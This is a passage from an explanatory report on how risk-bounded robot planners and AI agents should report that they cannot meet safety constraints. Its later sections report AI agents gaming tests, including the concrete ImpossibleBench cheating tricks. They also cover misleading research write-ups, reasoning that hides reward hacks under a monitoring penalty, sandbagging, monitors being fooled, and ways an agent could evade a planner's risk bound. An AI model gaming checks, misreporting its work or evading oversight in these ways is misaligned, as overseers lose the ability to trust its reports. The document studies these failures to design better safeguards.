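- the action under way, and what the robot will do next if nobody answers
- the time left in which an answer can still change the outcome
- the decisions open to the operator, with the risk that each would lead to

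Suppose that the delivery robot needs 15 seconds to creep forward, and that a colleague on the street could hold back traffic. Its message under the 5% bound might read:

> **Robot 14, Mill Street: holding back traffic within 15 seconds would cut the accident risk from 8% to about 2%.** Without help, the lowest possible risk is 8%, above the 5% limit for this delivery. The robot is creeping forward to find a place to park, with a one-in-five chance of ending up where the accident risk is 40%. If nobody answers, it will park if it can and otherwise take the least risky way out. It will not resume the delivery without permission. Giving permission would raise the total risk without help to 11.2%.

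The choice and the deadline come first because an operator with 15 seconds may read nothing else.

The message should be different if the planner has only run out of time. If the risk limit is 10% and the search stopped at 12%, the message should state that the planner has not yet found a plan within the limit and that its best plan so far has a risk of 12%. If the robot is parked, the operator can reasonably tell it to keep searching. That would be pointless after the message above, because in that case the search is complete.

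If the planner cannot determine which of two models of the bad state B is correct, it should report the minimum risk under each and what information would show which is correct. An operator who can see the street might be able to tell at a glance.

A stopped vehicle should report how long its battery will last, because the operator may have limited time to act. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026).

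### The Therac-25's error codes

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave its operators almost no information about what had failed or what they could do. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

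Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that some of the error messages on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, consisted of the word "MALFUNCTION" and a number. No documentation explained the numbers, and the messages did not show how serious a fault was. Some faults suspended treatment until the operator restarted the machine. Others only paused treatment, and the operator could resume it by typing "P". Errors occurred as often as 40 times a day.

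An operator who has typed "P" to proceed dozens of times without visible harm will probably type it the next time too. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be showing the same message, "MALFUNCTION 12, press P to proceed", whether the risk was 8% or 40%.

A clearer error message would have solved only part of the problem with the Therac-25. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of events in which the machine killed two patients, blames the obscure message, software bugs, a poor user interface and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently after detecting that something was very wrong. A planner should therefore make it harder to continue than to stay safe, and a single keystroke should not release it from a fallback.

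Reports also matter to people who investigate later. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a patient developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment in December 1985, but her treatment on the machine continued. Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after later accidents became clear. A planner should therefore store each report with the figures behind it, even if an operator has already dealt with it.

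### Warning before, during or after the action

A warning before the action is most useful because the operator can still change the plan. During the action, the planner can report what it is doing and accept help, but it can't pause for a discussion. A report afterwards can help only other robots and later trips.

For cars with a driver on board, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed timing rules. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand":

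| Situation | When the car must ask |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | As soon as the system detects it |
| Failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation | Immediately |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, though it may slow down. It suspends anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the first request. The car may begin the manoeuvre at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

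The car then turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The system switches off, the car cannot move away without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system. These conditions are much stricter than the Therac-25's, which let the operator resume treatment by pressing "P".

These figures imply long warning distances. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must alert the operator at least 524 metres before a planned event. At 60 km/h, the warning distance is about 200 metres.

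Ten seconds is far too long if a collision is imminent. If avoiding the collision would require braking harder than 5 m/s², the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

A driver who has touched the wheel has not necessarily taken control. In the Tempe crash, the operator braked about 0.7 seconds after taking the wheel. A test of takeover times should therefore measure when the driver first does something useful, although one driver's reaction is too little evidence to judge whether ten seconds is generally enough. The regulation partly deals with this by requiring the car to monitor whether the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or use of the controls.

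Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road-safety group ETSC have proposed a change to the newer global rules for automated driving, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. It would require the vehicle to fall back to a minimal risk condition if there is too little time to hand over control. This is sensible, since handing control to someone who isn't ready leaves the car without a competent driver.

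### Acting without an answer

The rule for planned events in Regulation No. 157 is a good model for any planner. It allows the car to request help from the driver, but requires a plan that works even if the driver does not respond.

Whether a planner should wait for an answer depends on how dangerous waiting is. Suppose that the delivery robot has not yet started to creep forward, that each ten seconds of waiting in traffic adds a 1% risk of an accident, and that help arriving at the end of the wait would cut the remaining risk from 8% to 2%. If q is the chance that help arrives, a ten-second wait leads to a total risk of

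0.01 + 0.99 × (0.08 − 0.06q),

which is below 8% if q is more than about 15%. If help takes a minute, the robot has already run a risk of 5.9%, and q must exceed 95% for the wait to be worthwhile.

The planner should therefore set a deadline before it asks for help, and carry out its fallback if no one has answered by then. It should base q on how quickly people are answering now, because an average from quiet days will be much too optimistic when many robots need help at once.

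### Finding a repair

A report is more useful if it proposes a change that would bring the risk back within the bound. For the delivery robot, cutting the chance of landing in B from 20% to 12.5% would lower the minimum risk to 5%, and so would cutting the risk in B from 40% to 25%. A colleague standing near B might be able to reduce the risk there by that much.

With dozens of constraints, it is much harder to see which one to change. *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes a program, CDCR, that finds which constraints to change in a schedule. In the paper's example, a scientist wants an underwater robot to survey a volcanic eruption. It is 8:00, and the eruption should start around 10:00, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The robot needs 45 minutes to get there and must arrive before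 the eruption. It must stay to collect samples for at least 30 minutes after the eruption starts, then travel 45 minutes back. The scientist wants the whole mission to take at most three hours, with less than a 5% risk of breaking any requirement.

CDCR works as follows:

1. It chooses a range for each uncertain time. The probability of falling outside the ranges is the risk, which must stay within the bound. Here, a range from 8:45 to about 10:51 leaves out 5%.
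2. It checks whether the robot could meet every requirement for all times within the ranges. It could not, because an eruption at 10:51 would bring it back at 12:06, more than an hour late.
3. It extracts a conflict, which is a set of requirements that cannot all hold. In this case, the conflict involves the latest eruption time, the sampling time, the return journey and the deadline.
4. It finds the cheapest way to remove the conflict, using costs that the user has assigned to each kind of change. It can move the ranges, loosen a time limit or raise the risk bound.
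5. It checks the new schedule, which may contain another conflict, and repeats the process until a schedule works or no permitted change is left.

The second step also accounts for what the robot can know when it acts. Yu and colleagues give an example in which one event must come exactly one unit of time before another. The later event will occur at an unpredictable moment between 10 and 15 units from the start. A suitable moment for the first event always exists, but no strategy can guarantee hitting it because the robot cannot tell when it has arrived. CDCR can resolve the problem by making the later event predictable or by letting the two events coincide.

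For the volcano, CDCR first asks for 4 hours and 10 minutes. The scientist allows only four hours. It then asks to raise the risk bound to 7.3%, and the scientist refuses. Finally, it proposes shortening the return journey by six minutes, and the scientist agrees. The normal distribution gives the risk of each version:

| Plan | Latest eruption the robot can handle | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original three hours | 9:45 | 69.8% |
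| 4 hours 10 minutes | 10:55 | 4.0% |
| Four hours | 10:45 | 7.3% |
| Four hours, return journey six minutes shorter | 10:51 | 5.1% |

Each figure includes a 0.6% chance that the volcano erupts before the robot can arrive. The last plan slightly exceeds the bound, because meeting it would require shortening the return journey by about six and a quarter minutes. The difference hardly matters here, but a planner should always round its proposals towards safety, or an operator may approve a repair that does not quite meet the bound.

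Yu and colleagues tested CDCR on 2,000 simulated dives, with a limit of 30 seconds because users will rarely wait longer. It solved 453 cases in time when uncertain times followed a normal distribution, and 1,640 when they followed a uniform distribution, in which all times within a range are equally likely. The normal distribution makes the calculation in the fourth step much harder, and that step took up to 90% of the computing time.

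The faster version can give misleading risks. Its uniform distribution extends only two standard deviations either side of the mean, which for the volcano is from 9:00 to 11:00. A plan that can handle any eruption up to 11:00 appears to have no risk, although the normal distribution gives it 2.9%. The four-hour plan appears to have a risk of 12.5% instead of 7.3%. An operator could therefore approve or refuse a repair because of an inaccurate risk estimate.

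The tests measured how long CDCR took to return its first answer, not whether it helped people make better decisions. The program handled most problems with fewer than 100 constraints, which Yu and colleagues consider enough for a ten-hour survey by several robots. A thirty-second wait is reasonable before a dive but not for a robot in traffic, so a planner should look for repairs before the robot sets off or after it has stopped safely.

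The smallest change isn't always a sensible one. In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem of changing a set of actions as little as possible to make a bad outcome impossible. In their example, an office procedure allows staff to approve an application that they have also escalated because of concerns about the client. One repair would require a check on the client before approval. Another would stop the "escalate" step from marking the application as escalated, which removes the contradiction but defeats the purpose of escalating. Each repair is a single change, so counting changes cannot distinguish them. They also warn that a local fix may create a new flaw elsewhere, so a planner should recheck the whole plan after every repair, as CDCR does.

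### Who may approve a looser bound

CDCR has a setting that determines whether it may propose a higher risk bound. This is a good safeguard, and the default for a robot among pedestrians should be to disallow such proposals.

If a planner could accept its own proposals, the bound would become another penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for each percentage point added to the bound and 5 for each minute added to the mission. Under the four-hour deadline, the planner could raise the bound by 2.3 points for a penalty of 23, or extend the mission by just over six minutes for a penalty of about 31. It would choose the extra risk, which the scientist refused. The scientist's objection might have had nothing to do with those penalties, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have included all their requirements at the start.

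Who should approve a looser bound depends on who set it and who bears the risk. The scientist can reasonably decide how much risk to take with the survey. A remote assistant who helps a delivery robot past an obstacle does not have the same authority to decide how much risk nearby pedestrians take. If the bound is a condition of a permit, the company's managers cannot change it on their own. California already treats some other changes this way. A robotaxi company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it expands the area where its cars drive, and must submit a revised passenger safety plan if a change would materially affect its approach to passenger safety, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains.

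An approval should name the person who gave it, cover one trip or one clearly described situation, and then expire. The planner should also record refusals. CDCR stores each refusal as a new requirement that later proposals must meet, so it cannot get a tired operator's approval by repeating the same request.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

Remote assistance that works well for one vehicle can fail when hundreds need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited long enough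 to add to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators more detail in January. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but this caused the cars no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, though Waymo says some were due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

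SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, wrote after a public hearing in March that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also reported more serious problems: staff had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, at least three cars obstructed the emergency services (one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes), and Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to city staff.

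Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it had for each car, so outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded the operators were. In a hypothetical case, 20 operators who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. They can keep up with 30 a minute, but at 50 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait about 14 minutes. Each car's request may be reasonable, but the operators are answering the same question hundreds of times.

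Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the disruption an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. This seems right about the individual cars, which did what their designers intended. But the designers had chosen to make a car wait at a junction for an answer, and that fallback depended on quick replies.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they ask less often. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), product director Chinmay Jain says that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo told the city hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more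 training and begun to sort problems by priority.

Telling the fleet once about a power cut is much better than answering each car separately, but it removes a safety check from many junctions at once. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to proceed, which Waymo's two accounts do not include. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but staff had confirmed an unknown number of them.

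Planners that report infeasibility need similar measures. If 50 delivery robots exceed their bound because of the same flooded road, the operator should get one message about the road that lists the affected robots, and should be able to redirect them all together. The list should also show which robots are blocking others. Stanford CIS pointed out that some stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and a jam like that is hard to clear if staff handle each car separately.

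Individual requests should be ranked by how much an operator's help would reduce the risk. Helping a robot in state B, where the operator could cut the risk from 40% to 10%, prevents five times as many accidents on average as helping one whose risk would fall from 8% to 2%. A robot with a 60% risk that nobody can reduce should come below both. Reports that a bound is unproven can wait in a separate list while the search continues, unless the robot is in immediate danger.

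More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 because of what police called a system malfunction. AP (2026) reported that one passenger's screen read "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes", but that nobody came. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that another passenger was stuck for nearly two hours on an elevated ring road, and that calls to the number on the screen were disconnected automatically. Although the first message described the fault accurately, its wrong arrival estimate may lead a passenger to stay in a dangerous place. The system should base its estimate on the current queue and tell passengers if it cannot give one.

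In May 2026, California's regulators asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures to limit disruption and how it communicates with riders, and the regulators approved its expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the power cut in objecting that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission ruled that this was a matter for the DMV.

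On 18 November 2026, several Waymo robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Neither account mentions a backlog of requests. The comparison does not prove that the new alerts work, because a forecast storm is easier to prepare for than a sudden power cut. However, with fewer cars on the road, fewer can need help at once.

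## When an AI agent hides that it could not comply

A coded planner such as RAMCP could report a broken bound with little more than one extra line of code, because a programmer has already written the test that detects it. Agents built on language models usually have no such test. The model receives its task and rules as text, then chooses each step itself, such as editing a file or running a command. If it can't finish the task within the rules, it has to detect this itself, stop and report the failure.

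An agent that keeps going when it cannot comply is usually worse than a planner that uses a fallback without reporting it. The planner gives up payoff to keep the risk low, while the agent is more likely to break the rule and keep the payoff, and the operator receives work that looks finished.

Training partly explains why a language model might hide that it could not comply. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can encourage or discourage what the model reports, just as it can any other output. Nobody scores the planner's comparison of risk with the bound, so nothing pushes it towards a convenient answer. FAITH's learned filter also gives no warning, but only because its designers left out a mode signal.

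### What the grader pays for

A grader that checks only whether the work looks complete rewards an agent for hiding its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking because they earn the reward without doing the work the developers wanted.

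Suppose that passing work earns 1 point, anything else earns nothing, and some other tasks are impossible within the rules. The average scores are then:

| Agent's response | Hard task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 |

The trick scores highest in both columns. On the impossible task, an honest report earns no more than a blank page.

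The report must earn more than the 0.5 that the trick earns. But the grader can't give 0.6 for every such report, because the agent would then do best by declaring the hard task impossible too. The grader should give credit only when the task really is impossible. An agent that is 80% sure the task is impossible then expects 0.8 times the credit, so the credit must exceed 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If the agent is only 50% sure, the credit must exceed 1, which is more than it would earn for completing a task.

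Catching tricks lowers the credit needed. Suppose a second check catches a share d of the tricks that fool the grader, and these earn nothing. If the agent believes with probability x that the task is impossible, an honest report beats the trick when

credit > 0.5 × (1 − d) / x.

With d = 0.6 and x = 0.8, any credit above 0.25 is enough. The trick is still better than an honest attempt at the hard task (0.2 versus 0.1) unless the second check catches more than 80% of tricks. This arithmetic also assumes that the tricks stay the same, but an agent that trains against the second check may learn tricks that the check misses.

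The grader also has to determine which reports are true. That is easy if the agent points to a contradiction in its instructions. It is much harder if the agent has only failed to find a solution, since the grader would have to solve the task to find out whether it was possible.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat when honest success is impossible. The researchers took two collections of programming tasks, in which tests check the code an agent writes, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification in one of two ways. A "one-off" change makes one expected value wrong. For example, a function should return 2 for a particular input, but the altered test expects 3. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different answer, so no consistent program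 can pass both.

The harder collection has 349 repairs to real software projects. Zhong and colleagues ran each of its altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The other collection has 103 short, self-contained problems, which they could not check this way because it had no standard solutions.

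The instructions told agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated, so the ideal pass rate is zero. On software repair tasks where the tests had one wrong value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. With conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. On short problems with one wrong value in the tests, it passed 2.9% of the time.

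Some agents edited the tests, while others found ways around them without changing them. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two contradictory answers. Another program counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which suggests that being stuck is not their only reason for cheating. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut can require an agent to understand the code.

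These rates measure rule-breaking, which is not always hidden. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one test's expected result and left a comment in the file explaining why. Other cheats were much harder to spot. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one as "backward compatibility", and Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the excuse. Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65% of the cheating on software repairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50%. On the short problems, monitors caught 86–89%.

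### Giving the agent a way to stop

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on short problems with conflicting tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests without modifying them, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Given the same instruction to stop, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. On the software repairs, that instruction helped much less, reducing GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

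One likely reason is that the agents were told to stop but had no way to do so. The program that ran them required a fixed number of turns and kept returning failed test results. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on software repairs with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option caused only a small drop in performance on the original, solvable tasks.

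This is the most useful result here for anyone designing an agent, because the exit is easy to add and requires no retraining. However, it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it is not a complete solution. Making the tests read-only worked well against that model, which cheated mainly by editing them, but does not stop other kinds of cheating. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the solvable tasks.

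All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers newer ones, describing 17 experiments on the short problems with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Every agent gets the exit, an instruction to write "ABORT" and explain why if it cannot complete the task as specified. An agent can also behave honestly by submitting a correct solution that fails the faulty test.

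Newer models are not necessarily more restrained. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that give agents an opportunity to cheat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these clues than three later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acted on fewer of those they found. The comparison covers only 69 examples. The tasks may also be solvable without cheating, so the results do not show how often the later models would report that a task is impossible.

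### Write-ups that leave out the failure

An agent can also fail at a possible task and then describe its work as a success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent an AI training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither agent had seen.

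On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. After Epoch AI excluded gains from outside the task's scope and allowed for the method's slower training, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look good. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention them at all.

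Both write-ups also described their methods in detail as though they were new and effective, and barely mentioned the existing work they were based on. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training, but did not credit it.

Owen and Bye write that the two original write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Like Cruise's first crash report, they left out what the reader most needed to know. They might therefore have passed a test for false statements.

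An accurate report would have been that the agent found no useful new method in 3,000 GPU-hours. This corresponds to a planner's "unknown" verdict, because SDPO proves that the task was possible. Graders also find this kind of report the hardest to credit, for the reason given above.

This was one task with a handful of models, so it does not show how common such write-ups are. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, Epoch AI's researchers had to check every claim by hand.

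### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a shortcut hidden in the answer is often visible in that reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened when Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model:

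| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the features in the second row rise in proportion to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty mostly failed to reduce cheating and made it harder to find.

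In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from the grader's input, the amount of wording about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Other penalties may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. This is plausibly because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written, and so drew a smaller penalty.

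If developers deduct points each time an agent reports that it cannot comply, they should expect fewer reports, whether or not the agent complies more often. They can penalise a broken rule that they detect in the work itself, but they should never deduct points for the report.

### Rewarding admission separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that goes further by rewarding the model for admitting that it did not comply. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats can keep any reward it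 gained by cheating and receive a second one for admitting it.

The model should keep the reward it gained by cheating even when it confesses, because deducting that reward would again give it a reason to hide the cheating. The confession grader doesn't have to be perfect. In the example from Barak and colleagues, a false claim of good conduct fools the grader half the time. An honest confession then earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. It probably will, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

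OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader for both its answers and its confessions. The tasks required sentences of a set length, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, which fooled the grader. But as training went on, it admitted more of its failures in its confessions, until it admitted nearly all of them.

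In a broader set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have concealed 22% of its misbehaviour. An operator needs to know the share of misbehaviour concealed to judge how much to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour.

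Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. The exception was a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which the model is told it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, it more often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but an operator also needs to know the reason for the wrong answers to decide what to do next.

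According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. This eases the concern about deception, but it also means that confessions are least reliable when the model has not noticed a conflict between its task and its rules. A coded feasibility test would be most valuable in those cases.

The incentive can also fail when a shortcut is subtle. Suppose the grader would discover a hidden shortcut only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a true explanation of it 10% of the time. The model then succeeds 99% of the time if it stays silent and 90% if it is honest, so training favours silence. The word-count experiment does not test this, because anyone can verify a miscounted sentence once the model points it out. Confession training therefore looks promising for blatant cheating but much less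 certain for work that is hard for people to check, such as the research in Epoch AI's test.

OpenAI describes confessions as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the instructions on its list and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They do not treat confessions as a replacement for reading the model's reasoning. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read only confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though those tests mostly concerned outside influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing.

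Asking an untrained model how it would behave is unreliable. When *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models an abstract description of a situation and asked them to predict their own behaviour, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Training can help. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had picked up a broad bad habit from narrow examples. Models trained to report on themselves could describe the habit in general terms, such as "I give false information", while models without that training produced no correct reports. Results were weaker in one of the three settings.

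A confession also comes after the work, so it can protect later users but is too late to keep a robot from entering the road. An exit like the one in *ImpossibleBench* is available earlier, so developers should provide one first and use confessions to find cases where the agent didn't take it.

### What carries over to a planner with a risk bound

These cheating rates don't apply to a planner such as RAMCP or T-UCT, because its feasibility test is a calculation that gives the same result even if its last report was unwelcome. The test's errors come from too short a search or an inaccurate model, and honesty training would not correct them.

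The findings become relevant if developers replace the calculation with a trained component. The failure network in ConstrainedZero is reasonably safe in this respect, because it learns from whether simulated episodes ended in failure, so a falsely low estimate counts as an error. If developers instead trained the network to maximise completed deliveries, or deducted points for every infeasibility report, low risk estimates would be rewarded, just as tricks are in the table above. None of these studies tested a risk estimator trained this way, but there is no obvious reason for the incentive to disappear.

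A sound planner can also give misleading results if a language-model agent operates it. Suppose the agent must get a delivery approved under the 5% bound, and the planner returns a minimum risk of 8%. The agent could raise the bound to 8%, so it should not have permission to change the bound. But as with read-only tests, the agent may still be able to get around a read-only bound. If it can edit the planner's model, it can reduce the assumed risk in the bad state B from 40% to 25%. The planner will then correctly calculate a minimum risk of 5% from a false assumption.

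If the planner relies on simulation, an agent can also get around the bound by repeating the test. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's risk is at most 5% takes 59 simulated trips without a failure. A policy with an 8% risk has only a 0.7% chance of passing this test, but an agent that repeats it 100 times has about a 52% chance of passing at least once. The agent could then submit only a passing result, much as the agents in Epoch AI's test kept their best training runs. The planner should therefore send its verdict directly to the operator, with the number of attempts and any changes to the model, and the agent should not be able to replace that verdict with its own summary.

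## Testing the fallback and the report

A planner may run for months without facing a situation where it cannot meet its safety constraint, so ordinary use rarely tests its fallback or its report. Random tests also include few of these infeasible situations. If 1% of the situations a delivery robot meets are infeasible, a random sample of 300 contains three on average, and about one sample in twenty contains none. A planner with no reporting code would be right in 99% of situations, because those need no failure report. Developers therefore have to create infeasible cases on purpose, and they should start in a simulator, where a failed fallback hurts nobody.

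### The test procedure

1. Build cases that are known to be infeasible.
2. Change each of them slightly, so that some policy just meets the bound.
3. Repeat both kinds with the search cut short.
4. Run each case to the end of the trip, since some faults appear only after the first fallback.
5. Score the robot's actions and the operator's report separately.

Changing the risk in the bad state B is enough to change whether the delivery robot can meet its 5% bound. If that risk is 26%, the minimum achievable risk is 5.2%, so the robot cannot meet the bound. If it is 24%, the minimum is 4.8%, and the robot can meet the bound by creeping and parking. The two cases look almost identical, so a planner can tell them apart only by calculating the risk.

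Testers usually cannot calculate the exact minimum risk for a large problem, but they often don't need it. Finding one policy within the bound proves that a case is feasible. To prove that a case is infeasible, they can solve an easier version in which the robot always knows its true state. Extra information cannot raise the minimum risk, so if the minimum for the easier version exceeds the bound, the minimum for the real one does too. ImpossibleBench checked its altered software tests with similar care.

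The Unsolvability International Planning Competition, held in 2016, used a similar mix for planning problems without uncertainty. Its organisers wanted solvable and unsolvable tasks with no obvious difference between them, including solvable tasks hard enough that a planner might give up. Each planner had 30 minutes to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". It scored only for unsolvable tasks that it identified, and one wrong "unsolvable" disqualified it from that whole family of tasks. Tests should penalise a planner with a risk bound just as severely for wrongly reporting that the bound is impossible to meet, which is a much worse error than truthfully reporting that it hasn't found a plan yet.

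For the third step, testers should stop the search after a set number of simulations instead of a set time, so that they can reproduce the result. They should include a case where the search ends before it finds any successful run. They should then repeat some cases on the robot's own computer while it is busy with other work, because the computer and its workload determine how much searching fits into a tenth of a second.

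### Four measures

For each case, let ρ\* be the minimum achievable risk, α the bound, and ρ the risk of the policy the robot actually followed. Let s be the risk that the operator has been led to expect, which is the figure in the report or, if no report arrives, simply α. The four measures are:

- **excess risk** = ρ − max(ρ\*, α), or zero if this is negative
- **missed-report rate** = infeasible cases without a report / all infeasible cases
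- **false-report rate** = feasible cases with a report / all feasible cases
- **gap** = s − observed failure rate

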